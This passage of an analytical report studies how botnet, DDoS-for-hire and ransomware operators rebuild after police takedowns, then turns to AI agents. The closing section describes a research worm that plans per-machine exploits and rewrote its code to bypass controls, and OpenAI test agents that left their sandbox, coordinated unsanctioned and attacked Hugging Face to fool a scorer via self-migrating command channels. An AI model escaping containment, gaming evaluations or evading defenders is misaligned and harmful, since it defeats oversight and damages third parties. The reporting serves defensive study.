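Operators change their systems after a takedown, but they don't always make them harder to seize. Security researchers disagree about whether repeated takedowns teach operators to build sturdier systems. TrickBot's move to routers, DanaBot's use of Tor and Conficker's 50,000 domain names all fit the view that they do. But Upatre became more centralised, and TrickBot's operators seem to have dropped signed updates within about two weeks. The same November versions of TrickBot had fewer command servers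 than before and no longer used Tor for the servers that supplied extra modules.

Operators of DDoS-for-hire sites may have learned from earlier seizures. For the nine sites seized twice, operators typically took an hour in May to go from registering a domain to having a working site, compared with eight hours for the sites that returned in December. The researchers think these operators were probably better prepared, though there were too few sites for a reliable statistical test. The sites seized in May also relied less on US domain companies, which had registered 88% of the domains seized in December and 69% of those seized in May.

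The perfect return rate in May is harder to interpret. If each of the nine sites had the same 52% chance of coming back as in December, the chance that all of them would return again would be 0.52⁹, or about 0.3%, so these sites were clearly unlike the average site in December. Their operators may have learned from the first seizure, or they may always have been the most determined, and the less committed had already quit. In the second case, police would face tougher opponents in each round even if nobody had learned anything.

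The other view is that the harm takedowns do to operators adds up. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft and partners cut off key Trickbot botnet infrastructure* (2020), Black Lotus Labs, a research team at the telecoms company Lumen, argued that rebuilding would take up time TrickBot's operators would otherwise have spent on attacks. Microsoft saw signs of this within a week, when the operators seemed to be concentrating on new servers and had turned to a competing gang to deliver their malware.

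Of the 48 DDoS-for-hire sites seized in December, 23 never returned, and the operator of one put its source code up for sale. Forum users became more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier, when many had dismissed the British police as unskilled. That fear may well have built up over several operations.

But the second wave did not measurably reduce attacks, although a reduction would be expected if the costs had accumulated across the whole market. *Assessing the Aftermath* therefore supports the cost argument much better for individual sites than for the number of attacks. Ife and colleagues could not show what caused the changes they recorded, so their study doesn't settle which of the two views is right.

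The TrickBot case suggests that how much a takedown hinders operators depends on how long the pressure lasts. While Microsoft was removing servers within hours, the operators achieved little with TrickBot itself. A year later, some of its servers had been running undisturbed for months. Ladutska and colleagues conclude that taking down a botnet is easier than keeping it down. Even in October 2020, the pressure was only on TrickBot, and its operators already had another program.

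### How long rebuilding takes

The time from disruption to return varied enormously, and it was longest where the operators had lost the most.

| Operation | What returned | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| TrickBot, September 2020 | Correct settings on the existing servers | Under 24 hours |
| DDoS-for-hire sites, December 2022 | Half of the seized sites | Median of 19 hours |
| DDoS-for-hire sites, May 2023 | All of the seized sites | Median of 42 hours |
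| TrickBot, October 2020 | A rewritten version | About three weeks |
| DanaBot, 2025 | A new version and new servers | Nearly six months |
| Emotet, 2021 | A new version and new victims | Nearly ten months |

If police take an operation down every T days and its operators need R days to restore it, it is offline for R/T of the time, as long as R is less than T. With one takedown a year, an operator who needs 172 days, as DanaBot did, is offline for 47% of the year, while one who needs 42 hours is offline for about 0.5%. To keep the faster operator offline half the time, police would have to take it down every three and a half days, which is impossible if each takedown requires months of legal work.

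An operator can therefore do much better just by working faster, without a better hiding place or a new technique. An AI agent that could set up servers in minutes would have this advantage even if it did only what TrickBot's operators had done. Speed would help the agent restore contact with infected machines before anyone cleaned them, though it would not bring back lost customers, as the operators of DDoS-for-hire sites found.

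TrickBot's operators added about eight servers a day. At three hours per removal, about one would have been working at a time. An agent that added eight an hour would have about 24 working at the same removal speed. To bring that down to one, defenders would have to find and disable each new server within seven and a half minutes. In Microsoft's fastest case, a hosting company acted less than six minutes after Microsoft notified it, but that doesn't include the time it took to find the server.

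## How ransomware gangs change names, and what police action did to them

A ransomware gang that loses its servers can rebuild them much as TrickBot's operators did, but it also needs a name that people trust. Victims have to believe that paying will get their files back, and affiliates have to believe that the gang will pay them their share. Police now attack that trust as well as the servers, and gangs often respond by starting again under a new name.

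### How the business works

The larger gangs have a small core group and many affiliates. The core group writes the ransomware and runs the websites where victims negotiate. Affiliates break into companies' networks, copy valuable files and then lock the originals. If the victim pays, the core group and the affiliate split the money. At LockBit, the largest gang of 2023, the core group kept 20% and the affiliate got the rest, according to Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout*.

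The Gentlemen, a newer gang, keeps only 10% of ransom payments. *Ransomware victim numbers flat as active groups hit record* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that leaked chats put its core group at about nine people, although by mid-2026 only one gang was claiming more victims. The Gentlemen's administrator built the control panel in about three days with AI coding assistants.

Most gangs threaten both to keep a victim's files locked and to publish the copies they have stolen. A company with good backups can restore locked files, but backups do not prevent publication. If a victim refuses to pay, the gang names it on a leak site, usually with a countdown to publication. *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research in which victims were willing to pay 5.5 times as much when the attackers had also stolen data. Some gangs now steal data without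 locking anything.

A victim must pay before receiving the key, and can never check that the gang has deleted its copy of the files. An affiliate usually depends on the core group to pass on its share of the ransom. A gang's name therefore becomes valuable when it has supplied working keys and paid its affiliates for years. But affiliates who leave keep their skills, and often their access to victims' networks, so they can work with another gang on their next attack.

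### Why gangs change their names

DarkSide changed its name to escape attention after its attack on Colonial Pipeline made it a priority for the US government. Its leak site went offline on 13 May 2021. According to Meurs and colleagues, it is unclear whether police took the site down or the gang did so to cover its retreat. In June, US authorities recovered part of the ransom.

By the end of July, the gang was back as BlackMatter. It announced on 1 November that it was closing because of pressure from the authorities, and its affiliates moved their unfinished negotiations to LockBit. That month, a gang called ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, began recruiting. The FBI said in 2022 that many of ALPHV's developers and money launderers had links to DarkSide and BlackMatter, so some of the same people had apparently worked under three names in about six months.

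Sanctions give gangs a different reason to change names. In December 2019 the US Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp, the Russian group behind Dridex. Americans could no longer legally pay it, and a company that did could be penalized even if it did not know who it was paying. Evil Corp's ransomware then appeared under a series of names, including WastedLocker, Hades and Macaw Locker. In 2021 the group copied the name of another gang's leak site, Payload.bin. By 2022 people linked to Evil Corp were attacking companies as LockBit affiliates, so a victim would have thought it was paying LockBit.

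A gang may also change its name because the old one has lost its value. Trend Micro notes that criminals will return to a botnet if it works, but a ransomware gang that has lost its affiliates' trust finds it harder to get them back. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) calls rebranding "a reputational reset and legal smokescreen".

These aims conflict, because a gang that wants to keep its reputation has to let affiliates and victims know who it used to be, while a gang under sanctions has to hide this from anyone who might pay. Researchers are therefore more likely to hear about name changes made to escape a scandal than about those made to get around sanctions.

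Names have also become short-lived. The average ransomware strain was active for 265 days in 2020, 153 in 2021 and 70 in 2022, according to figures that Meurs and colleagues cite from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. These averages include many small strains, some of which may have ended because their operators quit.

### How analysts connect old names with new ones

Analysts often start with the code when linking a new gang to an old one. Fabian Wosar of Emsisoft linked BlackMatter to DarkSide after finding the same unusual encryption methods in both. Shared code has since become weaker evidence because several gangs' source code and ransomware-building tools have leaked. Recorded Future counted 236 new ransomware variants between January and September 2025 and found that most of the new variants it tracked came from leaked material. SafePay, a leading gang that year, shared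 code with LockBit, but this does not show that the two gangs had members in common.

Contact details can be more revealing. Recorded Future found that three apparently separate variants, Root, Foxtrot and Pomochit, used the same email addresses for contact with victims. Usernames can also help. When police published the list of LockBit's affiliates, Trend Micro noticed one called "Stanton", a name used by someone who had disguised malware for the Conti gang. Another affiliate used the alias of a senior TrickBot programmer and had joined a month after Conti closed, though Trend Micro accepts this may be a coincidence.

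Meurs and colleagues sorted 15 renamed gangs by whether the old and new leak sites were active at the same time and whether the gang stayed together. In eight cases, the gang stayed together and its old site stopped being active before the new one started. In five, the sites overlapped, which would let a gang move its affiliates across gradually. The other two, Conti and Maze, split into several gangs.

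Some criminals falsely claim a connection to a well-known gang. A group calling itself Babuk 2.0 appeared in January 2025 and used the Babuk name to advertise for affiliates. Recorded Future found that other gangs had already listed 90% of its supposed victims.

The link between Hive and Hunters International is still in dispute. The FBI secretly entered Hive's network, collected its decryption keys and, in January 2023, seized its sites. Hunters International appeared about nine months later with very similar code. The criminals said Hive had sold its software to a separate group. That is plausible, because ransomware code changes hands. But former Hive members starting again would have had good reason to say the same thing, since affiliates knew the FBI had infiltrated Hive. The code fits both accounts, so only evidence about the people or the money could settle the question.

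### What gangs did after 29 interventions

Meurs and colleagues used leak sites to measure how gangs respond to police action. They analysed 12,250 victims listed by 134 groups between December 2019 and 4 March 2024. They searched for news of five kinds of intervention against each group: arrests, sanctions, frozen cryptocurrency, the release of a decryptor, and the takedown of a leak site. After combining actions that happened together, they had 29 interventions, 20 of which involved the United States.

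Twelve of the interventions came too late to test, because the group had already stopped listing victims (four cases) or rebranded (eight). The group continued after eight of the other 17, stopped after seven and rebranded after two. The study's abstract therefore says that nearly half of the interventions led groups to cease operations.

The study describes these as 17 groups, but some gangs appear more than once. Its lists of dates and outcomes show which gangs were involved:

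| Outcome in the study | Interventions | Gangs |
|---|---|---|
| Continued | 8 | Clop (twice), LockBit (twice), ALPHV, Avaddon, Black Basta, Trigona |
| Stopped | 7 | Egregor (twice), DarkSide, Hive, NetWalker, Ragnar Locker, and either Babuk or BlogXX |
| Rebranded | 2 | REvil, Prometheus |

The researchers also measured how long each kind of intervention took to arrive, counting from the group's first listed victim.

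| Intervention | Number | Mean time from first listed victim |
|---|---|---|
| Leak site takedown | 4 | 197 days |
| Decryptor | 6 | 316 days |
| Frozen cryptocurrency | 2 | 379 days |
| Arrest | 7 | 399 days |
| Several actions together | 5 | 604 days |
| Sanctions | 5 | 727 days |

Police can take down a leak site once they find its server, but arrests and sanctions require identifying a person, which probably explains most of the difference. All five sanctions came after the group had listed its last victim. A late action can still be useful, because people keep working after a gang's name disappears. In February 2023, German and Ukrainian police acted against suspected members of DoppelPaymer, which had listed its last victim 17 months earlier and had already changed its name.

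The researchers interviewed 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts, nine of whom expected leak site takedowns to be mainly symbolic. The study's results seem to contradict them, because five of the seven stops it recorded followed a takedown, either alone or combined with other action. But the case for takedowns depends heavily on what counts as stopping.

### Testing the study

The study counts DarkSide as stopped, although its own list of renamed gangs shows DarkSide becoming BlackMatter. It also counts Hive as stopped because the researchers accepted that Hive had sold its code, but Hive is on the same list. Egregor is counted twice among the seven stops, once for arrests and once for a takedown six days later. The stop credited to sanctions is either Babuk or BlogXX, and both had listed their last victim more than a year before the sanctions.

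The totals change if each gang is counted once and that last case is left out. Six gangs continued, three stopped (Egregor, NetWalker and Ragnar Locker), three rebranded (DarkSide, REvil and Prometheus), and Hive remains in dispute. Rebranding then looks about as common as stopping. Even this count may overstate how many stopped, because the researchers say NetWalker may have rebranded later.

Hidden rebranding would skew the figures in the same direction. The researchers looked for renamed gangs by searching security companies' blogs, so they would count a gang that hid its past as having stopped. They acknowledge that their list may be incomplete.

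The sample is also too small to give a precise rate. Seven stops in 17 interventions is 41%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 67% if the interventions are treated as independent. The real uncertainty is greater because some gangs appear more than once.

The study's main statistical test compares the seven stops with zero and finds a significant difference, with p below 0.001. A single stop is enough to disprove that gangs never stop after police action, so the test adds nothing to the count. The researchers also compared the two rebrandings with zero, got a p-value of 0.21 and concluded that groups do not rebrand after an intervention, even though two groups in their data did.

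Comparing these gangs with similar ones that police left alone would be more informative. The Record's *Ransomware gang takedowns causing explosion of new, smaller groups* cites an estimate by the security company Malwarebytes that around 30 groups disappear each year. Police acted against far fewer, so some of the gangs in the study would probably have closed anyway.

The timing is better evidence that police made a difference. NetWalker and Hive both listed their last victims on the day police acted, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But DarkSide's last victim also appeared on the day its site went down, and the gang returned within months. So a sudden stop is good evidence that an intervention ended the use of a name, but much weaker evidence that the people behind it gave up.

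The study also suggests that groups that continued after police action usually had fewer victims, but the difference was not statistically significant and the periods compared were very different lengths. ALPHV listed 687 victims in the roughly two years before police acted against it in December 2023, and 64 in the roughly 11 weeks afterwards. That is between 25 and 30 victims a month in both periods.

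The data also end too early to judge the outcome for two of the gangs. LockBit counts as having continued after the police operation of February 2024, but the data stop two weeks later. ALPHV also counts as having continued, but it closed the day after the data end. Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent small interventions instead of occasional large ones. This may be good advice, given the damage to TrickBot while Microsoft kept removing its servers, but their study did not compare the two approaches.

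### Operation Cronos

LockBit accounted for between a quarter and a third of all ransomware attacks in 2023, according to Trend Micro. On the evening of 19 February 2024, its sites went offline. An hour later they returned with a notice that Britain's National Crime Agency controlled them. The agency was leading Operation Cronos, in which police from about ten countries had got inside LockBit's systems and copied what they found.

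Police then used LockBit's own leak site to announce arrests, indictments, sanctions and decryption keys. They kept the site's design, including the countdown timers, but put the announcements where the victims had been listed. They published screenshots of the control panel to prove that they had done more than deface a website. They also revealed that LockBit had kept data belonging to victims who had paid to have it deleted.

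The screenshots included a list of 193 affiliate accounts. Affiliates who tried to log in saw a personal message saying that police had taken control and might contact them. Most of the usernames were common first names, so the list alone identified few people. But police also had the affiliates' conversations with victims, and affiliates could not be sure what else the police knew.

Twenty of those affiliates had registered in December 2023, about twice the usual monthly number. ALPHV was under pressure from the FBI that month, and LockBit's public representative, LockBitSupp, had been inviting ALPHV's affiliates to switch. They had moved from ALPHV to LockBit, and police had infiltrated both gangs.

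Police also hinted that LockBitSupp had been talking to them. Within an hour, people on Telegram were calling LockBitSupp an informer. In the following weeks, LockBitSupp searched affiliates' activity for infiltrators, removed affiliates who had never brought in a ransom and demanded a deposit from new ones. Police had made the gang suspicious of its own affiliates. This pressure depends on people fearing betrayal and arrest, so it might not work on an AI agent.

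LockBit opened a new leak site on 24 February, five days after the operation began. By the time of Trend Micro's analysis, the site had listed 95 victims, but more than two-thirds of them had been attacked before the operation, and others had recently appeared on rival gangs' sites. Trend Micro's monitoring showed a clear drop in LockBit infections, with only one small new campaign in the first three weeks. In one negotiation from that campaign, LockBit's side demanded just $2,800.

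Trend Micro was not neutral, since police had published its research on the seized site. LockBit's reputation had also begun to fall before the seizure. Two leading criminal forums had banned LockBitSupp, and one criminal had complained of not being paid. Still, the recycled victims are strong evidence that the gang was short of real ones, because a busy gang would not need to invent them.

### LockBit in 2025 and 2026

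In May 2024 police named Dmitry Khoroshev as LockBitSupp, and several governments sanctioned him. Unlike Evil Corp, LockBit kept its name. Arete, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, argues that this should discourage victims from paying and make it much harder for LockBit to become a leading gang again.

LockBit dropped out of the ten most active gangs in October 2024, according to Bitdefender (2026). In 2025 an unknown intruder broke into its rebuilt control panel and published the contents. Arete found 75 users, including administrators, and 4,442 messages from negotiations with victims in the leaked data. The gang had stored passwords without encrypting them.

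Bitdefender reports that LockBit listed no victims between June and November 2025, but Check Point identified a dozen organisations that it attacked in September, half of them with a new version called LockBit 5.0. Its leak site became active again in December. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) counted 163 LockBit victims in the first three months of 2026, which placed it fourth among ransomware groups.

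Those 163 victims were about 8% of all listed victims, well below LockBit's share in 2023. More than half of them appeared in January, and Check Point warns that some of the reports might be recycled or fictional. Only 21% of the victims were in the United States, down from over half previously. The gang may have been avoiding the countries that had pursued it, or it may have recruited affiliates who worked elsewhere. Sanctions could also have made American victims less profitable.

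After this recovery, LockBit listed fewer victims in each successive quarter of 2026 and dropped out of the top ten again between July and September. Montini's *LockBit 5.0 Ransomware* reports just 15 new victims in the 30 days to 16 November, compared with almost 80 a month before Operation Cronos in Meurs and colleagues' data. Nearly three years after the operation, LockBit is still active but much smaller.

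### ALPHV's seizure and exit

On 19 December 2023, two months before Operation Cronos, the FBI seized ALPHV's leak site. It had also obtained decryption keys for more than 500 victims. Arete's *ALPHV/BlackCat Disruption* reports that the gang and the FBI both had the cryptographic key that controlled the site's Tor address, so each could direct visitors to its own server. The gang briefly took the address back, declared the site "unseized" and sent visitors to a new site.

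ALPHV then announced that affiliates could attack hospitals, which its rules had previously forbidden, and that victims would no longer get discounts. Arete thought these threats were mostly for show, since affiliates were still offering discounts. But US agencies reported in February that healthcare organisations were the most common among the nearly 70 victims ALPHV had listed since mid-December, and that the gang's announcement was probably the reason. This looks like the defiance that criminologists describe, so the seizure may have made things worse for some victims.

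That month an ALPHV affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States. The company paid $22 million, and the affiliate complained on a criminal forum that ALPHV's core group had taken all of it. On 5 March the gang's site displayed a fake police seizure notice, and ALPHV closed in what criminals call an exit scam.

A core group that takes a share c of each ransom can gain an extra (1 − c)R by keeping the whole of a ransom R. It then loses its future income from the name, worth V, because no affiliate will trust it again. Cheating therefore pays if:

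(1 − c)R > V

If ALPHV's usual share was 20%, like LockBit's, it gained an extra $17.6 million from the Change Healthcare ransom. The FBI's action had probably lowered V by driving affiliates away and making further police action more likely. It may therefore have helped cause ALPHV's closure, although a ransom of that size might have tempted the core group anyway.

The closure did not help Change Healthcare. The Record reports that the affiliate still had the stolen data and offered it through another gang, RansomHub, which later expelled the affiliate. RansomHub became the leading gang after LockBit and ALPHV declined, then went silent in spring 2025.

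The FBI took ALPHV's servers and keys, but the gang could still claim to be in control, and it kept listing victims at its old rate until it sacrificed its reputation for money. Operation Cronos, by contrast, exposed LockBit's affiliates and its broken promises, and LockBit lost much of its real business even though it had a new site within days.

### Whether the harm fell or moved elsewhere

The decline of the largest gangs did not reduce the total number of listed victims. The first three rows below come from two Check Point Research reports, one for early 2026 and *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026). The last row comes from Davison's *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (2026), which reports the company's latest figures.

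| Period | Victims listed | Active groups | Share of the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 977 | 51 | 68% |
| January–March 2026 | 2,122 | 71 | 71% |
| April–June 2026 | 2,139 | 93 | 58% |
| July–September 2026 | 2,830 | 117 | 49% |

The latest total is a record, as is a separate count of 2,627 by the research company Comparitech, reported in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026). Of the 117 groups, 42 were claiming victims for the first time. Some of these will be old gangs under new names, so the number of groups is a poor measure of how many criminals there are.

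Leak sites are also an imperfect measure of attacks. Some gangs invent or recycle victims, and most do not list victims who pay quickly. Check Point put the share of victims who pay at 85% in 2019 and 23% in mid-2026. At those rates, 100 attacks would produce about 15 listings in 2019 and about 77 in mid-2026, so falling payments alone could have multiplied the listings by five. They can't explain much of the increase since early 2024, because the payment rate was already below 30% by then.

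Attacks continued partly because people who left disrupted gangs joined or started others. The founder of The Gentlemen, known as Hastalamuerte, had worked with LockBit, Embargo, Medusa and Qilin before leaving Qilin in a dispute over $48,000. Check Point Research reports that The Gentlemen had access to about 14,700 hacked firewalls, probably collected before the gang launched. It went from no victims in August 2025 to 166 in the first quarter of 2026. Check Point describes this as a recurring pattern in which affiliates scatter after police action and surviving gangs absorb them.

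Police have found it hard to arrest the leaders of ransomware gangs. Recorded Future argues that Russian authorities arrest money launderers and other expendable helpers but protect gang leaders who are useful to the intelligence services. When Germany announced the arrest of a suspected senior Qilin operator in October 2026, Arete saw no notable effect on the gang that month.

However, mistrust has made the business more expensive. Recorded Future found gangs demanding deposits of around $5,000 from new affiliates and expelling some after as little as ten days without an attack. Many preferred Russian speakers because they suspected that English speakers were researchers or police. In January 2026, the FBI seized RAMP, a forum where gangs recruited. Rapid7's *The Post-RAMP Era* (2026) found some of its users on a new forum that charged $450 to join unless they could prove their record elsewhere.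 Others moved to an existing forum with almost no checks, where LockBit and The Gentlemen already had accounts.

Smaller gangs are not necessarily better for victims. A large gang has a reason to supply working decryption keys, because future victims will hear whether its keys work, but a gang that expects to drop its name in a few months has much less reason to. Obscura, one of the newer gangs, used ransomware with a bug that made any file over one gigabyte impossible to recover, even if the victim paid.

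It is also hard to tell how much of the fragmentation police caused. The ten largest gangs' share fell to 57% in the third quarter of 2025, rose to 71% early in 2026 and then fell below 50%. Lagonsin attributes part of the latest decline to the end of a single hacking campaign by Clop. In the second quarter of 2026, police concentrated on services that many gangs share, such as money laundering, but the number of victims did not clearly fall that quarter.

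Falling ransom payments are the best reason to think that some of the harm has decreased. Chainalysis put total payments at $1.25 billion in 2023, and Check Point put them at just over $820 million in 2025, even though many more victims were listed. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the cases it handled between July and September 2026 ended without a payment. Coveware negotiates for victims, so its clients may not be typical.

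Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the average ransom payment in Coveware's data fell by 45% to about $1.03 million, while the median rose by 167% to $400,000. Large companies seem to have become less willing to pay millions, but the typical victim that paid was paying more. These figures also don't include the cost of closed hospitals, lost business or published medical records.

Better backups probably account for much of the fall in payments, since a company that can restore its files has less reason to pay for a decryption key. Police may also have helped by giving victims a reason not to pay to keep stolen data private. In Operation Cronos, police found that LockBit's servers still held the data of victims who had paid for its deletion, and any company negotiating with a gang could then cite that finding.

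## AI agents that change their methods during an attack

Botnet operators and ransomware gangs took hours to months to recover from police action. In 2026, three cases gave detailed evidence of AI systems responding to setbacks within minutes. Researchers released an AI-driven worm on a closed network, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and a criminal used an AI tool to move a botnet's command server. Nobody was trying to stop these systems for most of the time, so the cases are much better evidence of what agents can do in an attack than of how they would fare in a takedown.

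### A worm that plans a separate attack for each machine

WannaCry entered every computer through the same Windows flaw, so a patch for that flaw kept it out. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built that looks for a way into each machine separately. They left some details out of the paper to make the design harder for criminals to copy.

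The worm consists of a harness and an open-weight model from 2025, which the researchers did not retrain. The model runs on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computing. The harness leads the model through eight phases. In the first two, the worm finds other machines and works out what software they run. It then gets a foothold on one of them, gains administrator rights, and uses the last three phases to copy itself to that machine and start the copy.

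At each step of an attack, the harness calls the model separately to propose a plan, compare it with what has already failed, and choose an action. Small models tend to repeat ideas that have already failed, so after several failures in a row, the harness makes the model try a different theory of how the machine might be vulnerable. The worm's ability to adapt therefore depends partly on fixed code.

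The researchers also wrote the tools that copy the worm. The model kept making mistakes when it had to write the installation commands itself, so they gave it ready-made tools and left it to deal with whatever those tools could not handle. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over.

The worm installs its own model on captured machines that have a suitable GPU, so it does not depend on an AI company. Copies on weaker machines send their requests to those models. The main experiment did not test the installation step. The researchers had only 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once, so every copy used a shared pool. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the machines, the worm set up a working model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

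In the main experiment, the researchers released the worm from one machine on an isolated network of 33, which included Linux servers, Windows machines and connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The paper gives the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 is 70% of 33. It is 73.8% of 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities that the worm correctly identified.

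Only 44% of the attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, but other copies of the worm could try again. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, three attempts would be enough for 82% of machines and six for 97%. Since the worm still missed about 30% of the machines in a week, its failures were probably concentrated on a few hard ones. In two-thirds of the failures, the worm had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable technique but written faulty code. A newer model that writes better code would probably have succeeded more often.

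### What the worm could change and what it still needed

The worm changed its method of attack from machine to machine and could use flaws that became public after its model was trained. The researchers added three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026 and let the worm look up published information about them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. WannaCry only ever used one flaw, which an analyst could find by capturing a copy, but an analyst who captured this worm in March could not have listed the flaws disclosed in the following two months.

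The worm also sometimes rewrote its own code to get past a machine's security controls, although nobody had told it to. The researchers therefore could not trust its logs, so they checked each machine directly before counting it as infected. For the same reason, the controls that kept the worm inside the test network ran on the underlying computers, where the worm could not alter them.

Some of the worm's behaviour stayed the same. It used the same method to keep its access to each machine, contacted other machines in a recognisable pattern, and tried stolen passwords on one machine after another. Guan and colleagues suggest that defenders look for this behaviour, but they warn that it was easy to see because they had deliberately left out concealment. An attacker could instruct the same model to hide its activity.

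The worm's need for computing power would be harder to remove. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU. Copies on the other 28 depended on a connection to a model elsewhere, much as ordinary bots depend on a command server. If defenders isolated every machine that ran the model, the remaining copies could still carry out the fixed parts of their code but could not plan a new attack. The paper argues that the worm has no single point of failure because surviving copies would send their questions to another GPU and reinfect machines that defenders had cleaned. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because the owners of the simulated network did nothing and the worm's copies all relied on the shared pool.

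The network was also unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one weakness the worm could exploit, all the machines could reach each other, and none ran antivirus or other security software. On a real network, the worm would have to find the vulnerable machines among many secure ones, and some of its attempts would set off alarms.

The worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half the network, or roughly one machine every seven hours, because it called the model hundreds of times for each target. WannaCry, which did not need a model to plan its attacks, spread around the world in hours. Five days would give an attentive security team time to respond, although faster chips and better models will shorten that window. An attacker who started with only one GPU might progress more slowly than the worm did in the experiment, where the shared pool was available from the beginning.

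### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents left an OpenAI test environment and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off. A technical report OpenAI later published identifies two models behind the agents. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the work, was an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

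Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, although Hugging Face's early accounts refer to only one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined more than a thousand records of what the agents did and wrote as they worked. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

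The agents were trying to do well on their test. Hugging Face believed they had come to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended because of mistakes in the test. Neither account suggests that the agents were trying to avoid being shut down.

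Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July (Willison, 2026). Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July (quoted in Schneier, 2026), an average of 163 an hour. Most of them failed (Fortune, 2026). The agent found ordinary weaknesses, such as passwords that stayed valid for too long. A human intruder might have found the same ones, but could not have tried so many routes in four and a half days.

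### Command channels on public services

The agents ran their command channel entirely on public websites and never set up a command server of their own. noze's summary of the timeline, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, reports that they left instructions and collected results on text-sharing sites, in public datasets on Hugging Face, and at more than a hundred single-use addresses on a service that records web requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls the channel "self-migrating".

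This is similar to what the agent in the Lantern example does when it loses its server. Police could not have seized these websites without harming their legitimate users, and each address was useful only briefly. When one route out of a machine was blocked, the agents tried others. Their working environments were also short-lived, and in each new one they downloaded their tools again and reconnected to the channel.

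Most of the blocks the agents met were probably standing network rules. Hugging Face's staff did not yet know about the intrusion, so they were not closing channels in response to what the agents did. The agents got around fixed obstacles quickly, which is easier than keeping ahead of defenders who are also changing their plans.

Some features stayed the same as the websites changed. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) explains that the agents used one message format regardless of which service carried the messages. OpenAI adds that a script on the captured machines checked for new orders every five seconds. One of the botnets in the 2008 BotSniffer paper checked in at the same interval, so a detector that looks for regular contact might have detected both. But ordinary programs on Hugging Face's machines also contact Hugging Face often, so the detector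 might not have flagged the script's contact as suspicious.

The agents also reused an encoding key throughout the campaign. They had scrambled much of the data they stole, but the key appeared in the logs. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and other secrets. Investigators found the rest after they worked out the encoding and applied the key, which gave them a much better list of what to replace. As with the key that analysts found inside StealC, one discovery made a large body of traffic readable. But the investigators made it after the intrusion, so it helped with the clean-up and did not stop the agents while they were active.

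### The missed alarm and the response

Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected signs of the intrusion, but none of them paged anyone. The two summaries of the timeline differ slightly on why. ZenML reports that an AI system connected the signals but rated them as less serious than they were, so it did not page the staff on call. According to noze, the signals were never connected during the attack. In both accounts, the agents worked without interruption through much of a weekend.

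The delay was harmful because the agents moved so fast once inside. OpenAI calculates that they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Once staff were involved, they identified the software the agents had entered through, shut it down, and cut internal network access. They also closed an outside system the agents had been using as a base, with help from the company that hosted it. They revoked the stolen passwords and access keys, rebuilt the affected machines, and separated groups of machines that had shared one powerful credential.

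Hugging Face could take these steps without predicting what the agents would try next, because nearly every route depended on the entrance it closed and the credentials it replaced. If the staff had attacked the command channel instead, they would have needed to find every public website the agents were using, and the agents could have added another at any time. Hugging Face could do this because it owned the network. Police who take down a botnet do not control the thousands of offices and homes where the infected computers are.

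Investigators also needed AI to analyse the attack. Commercial models refused to analyse the agents' commands because the models' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. The company says the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. It advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident.

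### Whether containment stopped the agents

According to noze, the agents' last recorded action on 13 July came after Hugging Face's security team cut network access. Containment therefore appears to have ended what was left of the intrusion, but the number of actions had already been falling for more than a day. The hourly rates below come from the daily counts in the same summary.

| Date in July | Actions recovered | Average per hour |
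|---|---|---|
| 9 (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 176 |
| 10 | 1,135 | 47 |
| 11 | 7,677 | 320 |
| 12 | 3,892 | 162 |
| 13 (until 14:14) | 1,130 | 79 |

The rate halved between 11 and 12 July and halved again the next day. As a partial explanation, Wijk and colleagues report that a large share of the agents in two separate batches stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and the attack wound down afterwards. The investigators could not determine why the agents stopped. The batches had started at different times, so a simple time limit for each agent would not explain it.

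Containment and the end of many agents' runs therefore both seem to have played a part, which makes Hugging Face's response hard to judge as a test of containment. By the time the staff closed the agents' access, most of the agents that might have tried to return were no longer running. The staff's steps would have hindered a larger group too, but the evidence does not show how much.

### OpenAI's clean-up in early July

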